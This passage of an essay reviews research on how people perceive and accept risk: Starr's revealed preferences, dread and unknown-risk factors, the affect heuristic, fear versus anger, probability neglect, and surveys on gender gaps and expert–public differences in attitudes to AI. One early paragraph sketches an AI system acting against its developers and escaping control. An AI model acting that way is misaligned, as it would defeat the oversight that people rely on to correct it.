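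Near misses might also help explain why the disaster studies conflict. Many people who felt the 2011 earthquake strongly must have been unhurt, and some may have concluded that they could survive anything. The Javanese villagers also survived, but their villages were often damaged. Hanaoka and colleagues would need to compare men who suffered losses with men who only felt the shaking to find out whether this matters.

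### Catastrophes that leave no one to learn

In the flood valleys, the 18 people who have seen a flood can warn the others, but human extinction would leave no witnesses. People alive today would remember 20 years without an extinction whether the chance of one during that time had been 0.1%, 1% or 10% a year.

Survival may still be some evidence about the risk. A prisoner who survives a firing squad has reason to suspect that the soldiers meant to miss, even though she could never have observed the alternative. But even if we treat humanity's survival as ordinary evidence, like a dry year in the valley, twenty years of it would only move someone from 50% to 55% in favour of the lower risk, and one year would barely move her at all. Humanity's long survival alongside volcanoes and asteroids would then be good evidence that they rarely cause extinction, but not evidence about a machine that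 nobody had built until recently.

People can learn something from experience about the earlier steps towards a catastrophe. If extinction would require an AI system to act against its developers' wishes, escape their control and then overcome everyone's attempts to stop it, engineers can count how often the first happens, and perhaps the second, but not the third. The manager's problem is also worse here, because every failure that someone contains in time is a near miss. Each one should make people revise their estimate of how often failures occur, but the experiments on near misses suggest that many will take it as proof that the safeguards work.

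People may not apply lessons from one kind of disaster to another. If losing money in shares doesn't put investors off bonds, living through a pandemic may not make anyone more careful about AI. Whether it should make them more careful depends on what the two have in common. People can learn from a pandemic how quickly governments respond to a threat that doubles every few days, which is relevant to any fast-moving danger, but not how likely AI is to become one.

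People may learn more from personal experience about how bad a catastrophe would be than about how likely it is. Someone who has lost a home or a family to war may therefore reasonably demand a larger benefit before she accepts any chance of losing everything. Her demand would reflect what she values, and someone who had never seen a war could still estimate the odds exactly as she does.

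## How fear shapes judgements about technologies

Most people who are afraid of nuclear power have never been near a nuclear accident, so their own experience can't explain much of their fear. To explain it, researchers in the 1970s asked which features of a technology make people think it dangerous or refuse to accept it. Most experiments on fear itself came later.

Those experiments involve two kinds of fear. *Integral* fear is about the hazard being judged, as when a woman thinks about a reactor, becomes afraid, and then judges how dangerous reactors are. *Incidental* fear comes from something unrelated, such as a horror film she watched last night, but still affects her judgement of reactors. A frightening account of a reactor accident gives her facts as well as fear, and the facts alone might change her judgement. The film teaches her nothing about reactors, so if watching it changes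 her judgement, the fear is probably the cause.

### Risks people choose and risks they don't

In *Social Benefit versus Technological Risk* (1969), Chauncey Starr, dean of engineering at the University of California, Los Angeles, used accident statistics to estimate how much risk society will accept. His method is called revealed preferences. Otway and Cohen, in *Revealed Preferences* (1975), describe it as extracting preferences from data on a society's past decisions.

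For each activity, Starr estimated the number of deaths per person-hour of exposure and put a dollar value on the benefit. For voluntary activities, like hunting or skiing, he used what the average participant spent on them. For involuntary ones, like living with the hazards of electricity generation, he used the activity's contribution to the average person's income. Then he plotted risk against benefit.

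People seemed to accept roughly a thousand times as much risk from voluntary activities as from involuntary ones with a similar benefit. The accepted risk also seemed to rise with about the cube of the benefit, so people might accept eight times the risk for twice the benefit. Starr suggested that people use the death rate from disease as a yardstick for other risks. A rate of one death from disease per hundred people each year is about one death per million hours of life.

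He applied the same reasoning to nuclear power. He counted about four deaths a year for each million-kilowatt conventional power station. He treated this rate as a trade-off between harm and benefit that society had already accepted, and used it as a standard for judging nuclear plants.

The weak point of Starr's method is its assumption that people have accepted whatever risks they live with. A miner may take a dangerous job because there is no other work nearby, and a driver may not know how often people die on the road. Starr also counted only deaths, although he regarded this as a first phase of the work.

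The factor of a thousand is hard to interpret even if it is accurate, because voluntary activities differ from involuntary ones in other ways, such as how much control people have. A skier can slow down, while someone who lives below a dam can't do anything about the dam. People may care mainly about control, and Starr's figures don't separate the effect of control from the effect of choice.

### Thirty hazards and nine scales

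In *How Safe Is Safe Enough?*, Baruch Fischhoff, Paul Slovic and colleagues (1978) surveyed Oregon members of the League of Women Voters (a civic organisation) and their husbands. In *What makes risk acceptable?*, Fox-Glassman and Weber (2016) repeated the study as closely as they could with 75 Americans they recruited online in 2013.

Both teams used the same list of 30 activities and technologies, from bicycles and food colouring to handguns and nuclear power. One group of participants judged the risk of dying from each, and another judged its benefit to society. They gave the lowest item a score of 10 and scored the others in proportion, so an item with twice the risk got 20. Everyone then said whether each risk was acceptable and, if it wasn't, how many times safer or riskier the activity would have to be.

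Finally, they rated each hazard on nine seven-point scales. These covered whether people take on the risk voluntarily, whether death comes at once or later, how well the people exposed understand the risk, how well science understands it, how far skill or care can prevent harm, how new the risk is, whether it kills people one at a time or in large numbers, whether people can think about it calmly or dread it, and how likely an accident or illness is to be fatal.

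Some of the 2013 averages show how different two dangerous technologies can look:

| | Judged risk of death | Dread (7 = great dread) | Kills many at once (7 = catastrophic) | Control (7 = controllable) | Known to those exposed (7 = not known) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear power | 64 | 5.28 | 5.97 | 2.19 | 3.59 |
| Motor vehicles | 50 | 2.56 | 4.10 | 4.41 | 2.14 |
| Commercial aviation | 34 | 4.49 | 6.00 | 2.68 | 2.63 |
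| Bicycles | 20 | 1.61 | 2.33 | 5.42 | 2.22 |
| Food colouring | 17 | 2.06 | 2.56 | 4.18 | 5.04 |

Of the 30 items, participants rated nuclear power the most dreaded, the least voluntary, the hardest to control, the newest and the most likely to be fatal if something went wrong. They considered only commercial aviation more catastrophic, and only slightly. Fox-Glassman and Weber point out that cars kill far more people, but participants judged nuclear power riskier.

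Many of the nine scales rise and fall together. In the 2013 ratings, the risks that people thought they couldn't control were usually ones they hadn't chosen (a correlation of 0.80). This overlap makes Starr's result ambiguous. New risks were usually ones that the people exposed didn't understand (0.86). Because the scales overlap, Fischhoff and colleagues used factor analysis, a statistical method that combines correlated scales into fewer scores, and found that two scores described most of the pattern.

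The first factor, *dread risk*, was high for hazards that people thought catastrophic, certain to kill and frightening at a gut level. The second, *unknown risk* or unfamiliarity, was high for hazards that were new, involuntary, slow to take effect and poorly understood. In later studies, dread risk also included lack of control, and in 2013 it included involuntariness too. The meaning of "dread risk" therefore varies slightly between studies, but it generally refers to a hazard that feels uncontrollable, involuntary and potentially catastrophic.

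Slovic (1987), in *Perception of Risk*, mapped 81 hazards by how much people dread them and how unfamiliar they are. Nuclear power scored high on both, bicycles and swimming pools scored low on both, and microwave ovens were unfamiliar but not dreaded. Dread was the better guide to how risky ordinary people thought a hazard was and how strictly they wanted the government to regulate it. In one comparison that Slovic reports, members of the League of Women Voters ranked nuclear power the riskiest of 30 activities, while a group of experts, whose judgements followed expected annual deaths much more closely, ranked it twentieth.

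### What the replication did and didn't confirm

People's ranking of the 30 risks had hardly changed by 2013. The old and new rankings had a correlation of 0.83 for risks and 0.91 for benefits, even though the first study predated the Chernobyl disaster and the second surveyed a much more varied group.

The results on acceptable risk held up less well. In 1978, people who thought a hazard riskier also wanted a larger reduction in its risk, with correlations of 0.66 and 0.75 in the two groups. In 2013 the correlations were only 0.19 and 0.25, which Fox-Glassman and Weber could not distinguish from zero. The original participants also tolerated somewhat more risk from activities they thought more beneficial, in line with Starr, but this link had disappeared by 2013.

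Some of the 2013 answers look erratic. Participants who had judged risks gave handguns the highest risk score, 77, but on average were almost content with the current danger from them. They also wanted skiing, which they scored at 29, to be about 12 times safer. A few very large answers can produce averages like these, so the missing links may reflect the difficulty of the question more than what Americans will accept.

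Judgements from 1978 and 2013 give little support to Starr's assumption that society has already settled on acceptable levels of risk. In 1978, half of the judgements were that an activity should be safer, and only 40% were that its risk was acceptable as it stood. By 2013, the share of judgements that an activity should be safer had fallen to 26%, perhaps because many of the activities had become safer.

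Dread alone doesn't determine how dangerous people think something is. Commercial aviation resembles nuclear power on most of the scales in the table, but people judged it about half as risky as nuclear power and less risky than driving. The ratings also don't show whether people think nuclear power is dangerous because they dread it or the other way round.

### The affect heuristic

Finucane, Alhakami and colleagues (2000), in *The Affect Heuristic in Judgments of Risks and Benefits*, set out to show that affect, the sense that something is good or bad, comes before judgements of risk and benefit and shapes them. On their account, people who hear the words "nuclear power" picture something that carries a feeling, and they use that feeling as a shortcut when they answer questions about the technology. A bad feeling leads them to say that the risk is high and the benefit is low, even though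 nobody has told them anything about the benefit.

This would explain why, in many surveys, people who think a technology is riskier also think it is less beneficial. The pattern is puzzling because people tend to ban or abandon things that are both dangerous and useless. In reality, then, riskier things should if anything be more beneficial.

Weighing the pros and cons takes time, so Finucane and colleagues reasoned that people in a hurry would rely more on feeling. They asked 54 psychology students in Western Australia to rate the risks and benefits of 23 items. About half the students had no time limit, while the rest had 5.2 seconds for each rating, with an on-screen countdown and a beep if they were late.

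For each item, the researchers checked whether the students who thought it riskier also thought it less beneficial. The average correlation was −0.12 among unhurried students, only a slight tendency in this direction, and −0.37 among hurried ones. The difference was greatest for alcohol, with correlations of 0.07 among unhurried students and −0.71 among hurried ones. For nuclear power plants, the correlations were −0.07 and −0.30.

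The effect was less clear when the researchers checked whether each student saw the same items as both risky and useless. The average correlation between perceived risk and usefulness was −0.45 under time pressure and −0.33 without it, a difference of borderline statistical significance even by a lenient test. Hurried students might also have given similar answers to both questions because they had no time to separate them, whatever they were feeling.

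The second experiment changed what people knew. More than 200 students in Oregon rated the risks and benefits of nuclear power, natural gas and food preservatives, read a short passage about each, and rated them again. Each passage dealt only with risk or only with benefit. For example, one described how nuclear power doesn't depend on imported oil and can meet a growing demand for electricity. Reading it should make nuclear power seem safer if people judge both risk and benefit by a general feeling, but not if they judge the two separately.

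Most of the averages moved as the affect heuristic predicts. After reading that nuclear power had a good safety record, students lowered their rating of its risk from 7.48 to 6.61 on a ten-point scale and raised their rating of its benefits from 5.25 to 6.02. Individual responses fit the prediction much less consistently. Passages like this one changed the rating they were meant to change only half the time. When they did, the other rating moved in the predicted direction in 45% of cases, stayed the same in 31% and moved in the opposite direction in 23%.

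Efendic, Chandrashekar and colleagues (2022), in *Risky Therefore Not Beneficial*, repeated this second experiment with 1,552 people in the United States and Britain, using the same passages and a plan that they registered in advance. They confirmed three of the four predicted effects:

| What people read | What they were not told about | Average change in that rating, on a ten-point scale |
|---|---|---|
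| The risk is high | Benefit | Down 1.01 |
| The risk is low | Benefit | Up 0.74 |
| The benefit is high | Risk | Down 0.62 |
| The benefit is low | Risk | Down 0.14, where the theory predicts a rise |

Praising a technology's benefits makes people think it safer, but describing its benefits as low doesn't make them think it more dangerous. Readers didn't simply ignore the passages on low benefits, because the passages did convince them that the benefits were low. Efendic and colleagues suggest that learning about a danger arouses feeling, whereas learning that something is not very useful may not arouse much. People may also know that useless things are rarely very dangerous.

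The replication is strong evidence that information about a technology's benefits affects how risky people judge it to be. It doesn't show that feelings cause this effect, as Efendic and colleagues acknowledge, because neither team measured how the passages made people feel. Readers may simply take "risky" to mean "bad" and "beneficial" to mean "good", and so link the two ratings even if they felt nothing.

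The link between risk and benefit also depends on which hazards researchers ask about. Like the original team, Fox-Glassman and Weber found no relationship between the average risk and average benefit ratings of their 30 items. Their list included fire fighting, police work and surgery, which people rate as both dangerous and valuable. People can evidently admire an activity they see as dangerous, at least when the danger is part of the job.

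All the passages in these experiments were about the technology, so any feelings they aroused were integral. Efendic and colleagues also asked their American participants about their mood, which is incidental. The inverse link between risk and benefit was stronger among people in a more pleasant mood. However, earlier researchers had strengthened the same link by putting people in a bad mood, and few participants in the replication were in a bad mood, so it's unclear how mood affects the link.

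### Fear and anger

In *Fear, Anger, and Risk* (2001), Jennifer Lerner and Dacher Keltner predicted that fear and anger would have opposite effects on how dangerous something seems. Under the affect heuristic, both should make a technology seem more dangerous, because feelings are classed only as good or bad and both of these are bad.

Lerner and Keltner start from the beliefs that go with each emotion, which psychologists call appraisals. A frightened person typically feels unsure what will happen and unable to control it, whereas an angry person typically feels sure what has happened, blames somebody for it, and thinks that people can do something about it. Lerner and Keltner proposed that these appraisals carry over to whatever the person thinks about next, so a frightened person should see danger in an unrelated question where an angry person would not.

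Fearful people made pessimistic estimates of what would happen to them in life, while angry people made optimistic ones, much as happy people did. This was true both of people who were generally fearful or angry and of people in whom the researchers had aroused the emotion. Differences in people's sense of certainty and control helped to account for the results. The emotions were incidental, meaning that they had nothing to do with the events people were judging.

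In another of their tests, people chose between two programmes for fighting a disease. One was certain to save a fixed number of lives, and the other was a gamble with stated odds. Fearful people tended to choose the certain option, and angry people the gamble. Since everyone knew the odds, this looks more like a difference in risk tolerance than in perceived risk. But the test compared people with different temperaments, who may differ in many ways besides how fearful they are.

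After the terrorist attacks of 11 September 2001, Lerner, Roxana Gonzalez and colleagues ran a much larger test, reported in *Effects of Fear and Anger on Perceived Risks of Terrorism* (2003). In an experiment with a nationally representative sample of 973 Americans aged 13 to 88, they used writing tasks and news coverage to make some participants more afraid about the attacks and others angrier. Fear raised people's estimates of risk and made them plan more precautions, while anger did the opposite. The researchers found the same pattern for the fear and anger that people already felt. Women gave higher estimates of risk than men, and differences in emotion accounted for 60 to 80% of that gap.

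In this case the emotions were integral to the questions about terrorism, which makes the experiment more realistic but harder to interpret. Frightening news about terrorism may contain different facts from infuriating news, and those facts may cause some of the effect. Lerner and Keltner found the same contrast with incidental emotions, which is reassuring because this problem doesn't arise there.

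The contrast between fear and anger matters for technology because the same accident can make some people afraid and others angry. After hearing about a chemical leak, one person may worry about what else could leak, while her neighbour may be furious with the company. Both may want the plant closed, but on this theory the neighbour should think another leak less likely than she does, and he may want the closure mainly as a punishment. An opinion poll that asks whether people are "concerned" would count both responses as the same.

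*The influence of fear on risk taking*, a meta-analysis by Sean Wake, Jolie Wormwood and Ajay Satpute (2020), combined 136 results from 9,544 participants to estimate the size of fear's effect. On average, more fearful people estimated risks as higher and took fewer of them, with a correlation of 0.22, which accounts for about 5% of the differences between people. The results varied widely, and the researchers couldn't explain most of the variation. They also combined experiments that made people afraid with studies that only compared anxious and calm people, so the correlation isn't purely an effect of fear.

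### When the odds stop mattering

A frightened person might also focus so much on how bad an outcome would be that she stops considering whether it is more likely than she would accept.

Yuval Rottenstreich and Christopher Hsee (2001) tested something close to this in *Money, Kisses, and Electric Shocks*. They asked people to imagine an experiment that carried some chance of a painful but harmless electric shock, and to say how much they would pay to avoid it. Other people imagined a chance of losing $20. Some participants faced a 1% chance of the bad outcome and others a 99% chance. These were the typical (median) answers:

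| | 1% chance | 99% chance |
|---|---|---|
| Losing $20 | $1 | $18 |
| Electric shock | $7 | $10 |

The amounts people would pay to avoid losing money are fairly sensible. Someone who cared only about expected value would pay 20 cents to avoid a 1% chance of losing $20 and $19.80 to avoid a 99% chance. However, the amounts people would pay to avoid the shock hardly depend on the odds. If avoiding an almost certain shock is worth $10, avoiding a 1% chance of one should be worth about 10 cents, but people offered about $7.

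Rottenstreich and Hsee thought that people respond strongly to the difference between no chance and some chance, and between near-certainty and certainty, but that emotion makes them less sensitive to differences in between. Once a shock is possible, people imagine it, and imagining it is as unpleasant at a 1% chance as at 99%.

The legal scholar Cass Sunstein argued in a 2002 article that when an outcome arouses strong emotion, people attend to how bad it would be and not to how likely it is. He called this *probability neglect*, which is also the article's title. He asked law students what they would pay to remove a small risk of cancer from drinking water. When the risk was ten times as large, they offered more, but much less than ten times as much.

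That result is weaker evidence than it seems, because people are poor at telling one tiny probability from another even when they are calm. The comparison between the shock and the money is more informative because the odds were the same for both, but the difference may not be due to emotion. A. Peter McGraw, Eldar Shafir and Alexander Todorov (2010), in *Valuing Money and Things*, point out that people can work out 1% of $20 but don't know how to take 1% of a shock. They argue that people respond less to probability when the outcome isn't money, whether or not it arouses much emotion.

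Rottenstreich and Hsee also ran a pleasant version of their experiment, in which people chose between $50 and a kiss from their favourite film star. Most preferred the money when either was certain, but most preferred the kiss when each had only a 1% chance. Many Labs 2 (Klein and colleagues, 2018), which repeated 28 psychology experiments with participants from many countries, included this one and did not reproduce the effect. The project didn't repeat the version with the shock, so it didn't directly test whether fear makes people neglect probability, but both versions rest on the same theory.

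There is therefore better evidence that people respond weakly to the odds of an unpleasant outcome than that fear is the reason. If a person would pay $7 to avoid a 1% chance of harm and only $10 to avoid a 99% chance, telling her that engineers have cut the chance from 1% to 0.1% is unlikely to reassure her, whatever the reason. The reason does affect what might work instead. If she can't do arithmetic with a harm that has no price, a clearer comparison might help, but if fear keeps her from considering the odds, she might need to calm down first.

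### Does fear lower risk tolerance itself?

To test whether fear lowers the chance of harm a person will accept, an experimenter has to hold that person's beliefs about the odds fixed. Alain Cohn, Jan Engelmann and colleagues tried to do this in *Evidence for Countercyclical Risk Aversion* (2015). They wanted to know why investors seem to become more cautious in a crash, when falling share prices also change people's wealth and expectations.

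In one experiment, financial professionals each saw a chart of a fictitious stock market that was either booming or crashing. They answered questions about how they would invest in that market, then decided how much real money to put into an unrelated risky investment with stated odds of success. Those who had seen the crash reported more fear and invested less.

Seeing a crash could also have made them cautious by reminding them that they could lose their jobs and savings, a background risk like the flood that the Javanese villagers expected. Cohn and colleagues avoided this problem in a second experiment by using electric shocks, which don't make anyone poorer. They frightened students by threatening them with shocks while the students decided how much to invest. Students threatened with strong shocks invested less than those threatened with mild ones.

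Luigi Guiso, Paola Sapienza and Luigi Zingales (2018) report a similar result in *Time varying risk aversion*. Students who were shown a gruesome scene from a horror film then made more cautious choices about gambles than students who weren't.

The finding about booms and crashes has not replicated well outside finance. Despoina Alempaki, Chris Starmer and Fabio Tufano (2019), in *On the priming of risk preferences*, tried to produce similar effects in experiments with more than 1,900 people from a broader population. They found no systematic effect on risk preferences and questioned whether fear was the mechanism. Professionals may react more strongly to a picture of a crash because they have more to lose in one. Noise in lottery choices could hide a small effect, but with so many participants a large effect on ordinary people should have been visible.

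The studies that used a shock or a horror film are better evidence that fear can reduce risk tolerance than the one that used a chart, because a chart is less frightening. They show how fear affects risk tolerance in the minutes when a person is afraid, but not whether fear explains the lasting changes that some researchers have found after disasters.

In all of these experiments, the fear was incidental, meaning it had nothing to do with the decision, and the stakes were sums of money. A fear of reactors is integral to a decision about reactors. The two effects are then much harder to separate, because almost anything that makes a person more afraid of a reactor also gives her a reason to think it more dangerous. Stating the odds doesn't fully solve this. If an engineer tells a frightened woman that the yearly chance of a meltdown is one in a million and she rejects the reactor, she may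 be willing to accept less risk than her calmer neighbour, or she may not believe the engineer.

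## Whether personal risk tolerance predicts attitudes to AI

Someone who says in a survey that AI's risks outweigh its benefits may think AI is very dangerous, expect little good from it, or have a low risk tolerance. Researchers therefore need to measure risk tolerance separately.

Sophie Borwein, Beatrice Magistro and colleagues collected data on risk and attitudes toward AI. They presented their results at a conference as *Risk and the Gender Gap in Attitudes toward Artificial Intelligence* and published them in *PNAS Nexus* in January 2026 as *Explaining Women's Skepticism toward Artificial Intelligence*.

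### Women, men and a coin toss

The researchers surveyed 3,049 Americans and Canadians in November 2023 through the polling company YouGov's opt-in panel. Respondents chose between $1,000 for certain and a 50% chance of $2,000. Northeastern Global News' *Faced with uncertainty, women are more skeptical of AI than men* (2026) explains that the researchers classed those who took the sure money as risk-averse and the others as risk-takers. Respondents also rated, from 0 to 10, how strongly they agreed that the risks of generative AI (AI that produces text or images, like ChatGPT) outweigh its benefits for themselves and their communities.

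Women gave an average rating of 4.87 and men 4.38, according to The Brighter Side's *Women think artificial intelligence is riskier than men do, study finds*. They differed by about half a point on an eleven-point scale, and both averages were slightly below the midpoint, so even women leaned a little towards disagreeing that the risks of AI outweigh the benefits. Ulea (2026), in *Women are more sceptical of AI than men*, wrote that women were about 11% more likely to say that the risks outweighed the benefits. That misreads the figure, because it was women's average rating that was 11% higher.

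Women chose a guaranteed $1,000 over a gamble more often than men did. Among people who chose the gamble, men and women saw AI as about equally risky. Their views differed only among the risk-averse, who chose the guaranteed money.

The greater caution women showed in the coin toss doesn't fully explain why they were more sceptical than men. If it did, cautious women would be no more sceptical than cautious men, but they were. Either something else distinguishes the two groups, or the coin toss doesn't capture all of the difference in their risk tolerance.

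The difference between the shares of women and men who are cautious might explain little of the gap in their ratings of AI risk. Suppose 70% of women and 60% of men took the sure money, and cautious people of either sex rated AI one point riskier than bold people did. The extra cautious women would then raise the women's average by 0.1 points, about a fifth of the actual gap. To produce the whole gap, cautious people would have to rate AI 4.9 points riskier, nearly half the scale. These shares are invented, but a difference of 10 percentage points isn't obviously too small. IZA World of Labor's *Gender differences in risk attitudes* reports that recent studies have found smaller and more variable differences between men and women than earlier research suggested.

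A single coin toss is a crude measure of risk tolerance. Someone who would accept $950 instead of the toss and someone who would accept $500 both take the $1,000, so the researchers put them in the same group. If the cautious women were more cautious than the cautious men, some of the remaining gap could still be due to risk tolerance. Lottery choices are also unreliable, which would hide part of any real effect. The study therefore supports a role for risk tolerance in the gender gap, but it doesn't establish how large that role is.

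Women were also 6 to 7 percentage points more likely than men to say they didn't know what AI's benefits were. Even someone with a high tolerance for risk has little reason to accept any if she can't name a benefit.

### What the experiment varied

In an experiment, the researchers also had participants read about a company considering generative AI, and varied the chance that adopting it would create more jobs than it destroyed, from 100% down to 30%. At 100%, men and women supported adoption about equally. At 30%, women's average support was 2.63 out of 5 and men's was 2.98. Magistro told Northeastern Global News that the gap seemed to be about "aversion to uncertainty".

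The researchers assigned the odds at random, so they can conclude that worse odds caused support to fall, and that it fell further among women. But they can't tell whether women's lower risk tolerance caused the steeper fall, because they can't assign risk tolerance at random in a survey like this one.

Differences in what people stand to lose could produce the same pattern. For example, a man and a woman at the company might each expect to gain $1,000 if AI adds jobs. If it doesn't, he expects to lose $1,000 but she expects to lose $2,000, because she does clerical work that AI could take over. Both care only about expected value, so neither is risk-averse. When job gains are guaranteed, each expects to gain $1,000. When the chance of job gains is 30%, he expects to lose $400 on average and she expects to lose $1,100. The gap between them widens as the odds get worse and closes when the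 gains are certain, as it did in the experiment.

Lowering the chance of a net gain in jobs from 100% to 30% makes the prospect worse as well as less certain. The outcome is most uncertain at 50%, and at 30% a net gain is unlikely. To isolate aversion to uncertainty, the researchers would need to compare a small guaranteed gain in jobs with a gamble with the same average gain. They could also check whether support fell faster among the men who took the sure $1,000 than among the men who gambled, which would link the response to risk tolerance without relying on a comparison between the sexes.

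Borwein and colleagues attribute the gender gap to exposure as well as risk tolerance. By exposure they mean how likely a person is to be harmed by AI at work. They used education as a proxy, assuming that graduates can adapt more easily. Graduates did see less risk, but women saw more risk than men with the same level of education. Fortune (2026) reports that the gap appeared both for women whose jobs AI might complement and for women whose jobs it might automate.

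Other evidence on exposure is mixed. In *The social anatomy of AI anxiety*, a survey of about 1,150 people, men were slightly more anxious than women about AI replacing jobs, while women were slightly more afraid of machines rebelling. The differences were 0.11 and 0.15 points, small compared with the variation within each sex. *Gender differences in artificial intelligence* found that women were more anxious about AI overall and had less positive attitudes to it. Fear can raise perceived risk and may lower risk tolerance, so some of the apparent effect of caution could be an effect of fear.

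Men and women also differ in how much they use AI, and the gap varies with the risk they name. *Women Worry, Men Adopt?* (2026) compares people who named the same risk. Of those who named harm to mental health, about 24% of men and 12% of women used generative AI frequently. Of those who named job displacement, the figures were 13% and 10%, and of those who named disinformation, women used it as often as men. If a general difference in risk tolerance explained the gap, it would be odd for the gap to disappear among people who named disinformation. However, people who name the same risk can disagree about how serious it is, so this comparison doesn't hold their beliefs fixed.

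### Cars and recommendations

Risk tolerance may be more clearly linked to attitudes when people are deciding whether to use a particular product. *The effects of risk preferences on consumers' reference-dependent choices for autonomous vehicles* measured people's risk preferences with a lottery and a questionnaire, then asked them to choose between conventional and self-driving cars in hypothetical situations. The more risk-tolerant consumers were more inclined to choose self-driving cars, whether private or shared. People considering a private one would pay about 28,900 yuan more to be free of liability for crashes and about 30,700 yuan more for better data security, so they cared about legal and data risks as well as injury.

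For *Understanding Risk Preference and Risk Perception*, Wei, Zhou and colleagues (2025) surveyed 406 people to compare a high-risk use of AI, self-driving cars, with a low-risk one, the recommendation algorithms that pick which videos or products to show people. Most respondents leaned towards caution, but the risk preferences of different social and economic groups varied between the two technologies. People's concerns clustered around a few risks for self-driving cars but were more scattered for recommendation algorithms.

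This fits the earlier finding that people can be bold in one domain and cautious in another. It also suggests that "attitude to AI" may be too broad for risk tolerance to predict well, because someone might let an algorithm choose her music but refuse to let one drive her to work.

A survey of 406 people is large enough to find a modest link in the sample as a whole. If noisy measurement weakened the correlation to 0.15, the researchers would still have about an 86% chance of detecting it. In a subgroup of 100 people, the chance would be about one in three, so comparisons between small social groups need larger samples.

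Buying a car is also very different from judging AI policy, because the buyer chooses the risk for herself and can go back to her old car.

### Experts, the public and 71 scenarios

AI experts tend to be more positive about AI than the public. They might believe different things about it, or they might mind the risks less. *Misalignments in AI Perception* (Brauner, Glawe and colleagues, 2024) provides data that help separate these explanations, although it doesn't measure risk tolerance directly.

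They asked 1,100 members of the German public and 119 academic AI experts about 71 things that AI might do in the next ten years, such as creating many jobs or considering humans a threat. Each person rated 15 of them, picked at random. The researchers put the average ratings on a scale from −100 to +100:

| | Experts | Public |
|---|---|---|
| How likely | 25.2 | 12.7 |
| How risky | 19.3 | 34.7 |
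| How beneficial | 15.3 | −5.2 |
| Overall, good or bad | −4.0 | −19.7 |

The researchers then estimated how people's overall judgements depended on the risks and benefits they perceived. The equation has the same form as the one Weber and colleagues used for students' choices:

Experts: Overall = −10.1 + 0.623 × Benefit − 0.195 × Risk

Public: Overall = −3.6 + 0.703 × Benefit − 0.361 × Risk

The experts gave risk about a third as much weight as benefit, and the public gave it about half as much. This looks like a difference in risk tolerance, which might explain why experts are more positive.

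Differences in perceived risk and benefit, not in risk tolerance, account for the entire gap between the experts' and the public's attitudes to AI. Putting the public's average perceptions of risk and benefit into the experts' equation gives −20.1, almost exactly the public's actual score of −19.7. Putting the experts' perceptions into the public's equation gives 0.2, slightly more positive than the experts' actual score of −4.0. The experts give risk less weight, but they also start from a more negative baseline, and the two roughly cancel out.

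So these equations suggest that the experts would have been just as negative as the public if they had seen as much risk and as little benefit. The calculation assumes that perceptions of risk and benefit come before the overall judgement, but the affect heuristic implies that the overall judgement can come first. People who saw more risk tended to see less benefit, and this correlation was stronger among the public (−0.64) than among the experts (−0.30). Brauner and colleagues recruited the experts partly through their own professional networks, so these experts may not be typical of people who build AI.

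The two groups' beliefs also differed in ways that have little to do with caution. Compared with the experts, the public thought AI was more likely to destroy humanity or escape human control. The experts were more confident that AI would improve people's health, but also that it would favour certain groups of people.

### Politics, personality and trust

Political values might explain attitudes to AI better than risk tolerance does. According to the legal scholar Dan Kahan's theory of *cultural cognition*, people tend to judge danger in ways that fit the values of their social groups. On this theory, two people with the same risk tolerance can read the same safety report and disagree about the danger, because accepting its conclusion would put one of them at odds with her friends.

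In *Conservatism predicts aversion to consequential Artificial Intelligence*, Noah Castelo and Adrian Ward found some evidence that more politically conservative people see more risk in using AI for medical diagnosis and driving. The effects were modest. A person one standard deviation more conservative than average rated driverless cars about 0.22 standard deviations riskier and medical AI 0.14 riskier. For AI in general, the figure was 0.08, too small to distinguish from zero, but the difference between 0.08 and 0.14 may also be due to chance. Men saw less risk than women in all three cases, even after controlling for conservatism.

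The link with politics may also differ between men and women. *Cognitive impairment and danger to humanity, or personal assistant and learning tool?* found that right-wing authoritarianism, a personality measure of deference to authority and tradition, predicted less positive attitudes to AI more clearly among men than among women. On fear rather than risk tolerance, Brauner and colleagues cite a study by Sindermann and colleagues that linked fear of AI to neuroticism, a tendency towards anxiety and other unpleasant emotions, in both China and Germany.

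Risk tolerance could still play a role alongside these traits. To compare them fairly, researchers would have to measure risk tolerance, political values and personality about equally well in the same people. If they used a ten-item scale for conservatism and a single coin-toss gamble for risk tolerance, conservatism could seem to predict attitudes better just because it was measured better.

Trust may also predict attitudes to AI, since most people can't inspect an AI system and have to rely on somebody's word that it's safe. *Benefit–Risk Perceptions and Public GenAI Acceptance* reports three survey experiments with Chinese internet users, and found that trust in regulators made a difference only in some situations. Every description of risk made people less willing to accept generative AI. The threat of losing personal property had the largest effect, followed by harm to social welfare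 and then by technical and ethical conflicts. These results suggest that people respond most to risks of personal loss.

### What predicts support for regulation

The largest of these studies, Lundgren and Tallberg's *Governing Artificial Intelligence* (2026), surveyed 14,239 people in Brazil, China, Germany, India, South Africa, the United Kingdom and the United States about AI policy in December 2025. On average, respondents in each of the seven countries agreed that AI requires regulation.

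Lundgren and Tallberg also used a conjoint experiment, because asking people only whether they favour regulation doesn't reveal what they would give up for it. Respondents saw pairs of imaginary proposals for regulating AI in the workplace, in policing or in war, and chose the one they preferred. Each proposal aimed either to protect people's safety or to promote innovation, came from either governments or technology firms, and applied either nationally or internationally. These features were combined at random, so Lundgren and Tallberg could estimate how much each affected people's choices.

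Safety mattered most to respondents, who chose proposals that aimed at safety about 56% of the time and those that aimed at innovation about 44%, a difference of 12 percentage points. Their preferences for government over firms and for international over national rules were about a quarter as large. Respondents in every country chose safety more often than innovation, although the difference in China could have been due to chance. People with high incomes, high education and managerial or professional jobs preferred safety less strongly than others.

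People who saw AI as a greater risk were more likely to support regulation and had a stronger preference for safety over innovation. So did people who found AI's consequences unpredictable or expected it to affect them personally. Political ideology didn't predict support for regulation, nor did occupation, gender, or trust in government or technology firms.

That seems to conflict with the research on women's scepticism, particularly an experiment described in ScienceBlog's *Why Women View AI with Greater Caution than Men*. Women's support for government intervention rose as the job outlook worsened, while men's barely changed. But Lundgren and Tallberg's statistical model included perceived risk along with gender. If women favour regulation because they see more risk, comparing men and women who see the same risk will make the difference disappear. The same could be true of politics or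 trust, if they affect support for regulation only by changing how dangerous people think AI is.

Ideology may also affect some attitudes differently from others. A conservative may think driverless cars are dangerous but still not trust the government to regulate them. Lundgren and Tallberg measured ideology by people's views on income equality, public ownership and the government's responsibilities, so they may have missed the social values that matter most in cultural cognition.

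The survey measured perceived risk with a question about whether AI is an opportunity or a risk to human society, answered on a scale from "always an opportunity" to "always a risk". Someone who expects few benefits might choose the risk end without expecting a disaster. Because the survey had no separate measure of risk tolerance, it can't show whether cautious people want more regulation than bold people who see the same danger.

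### An evening at Harvard

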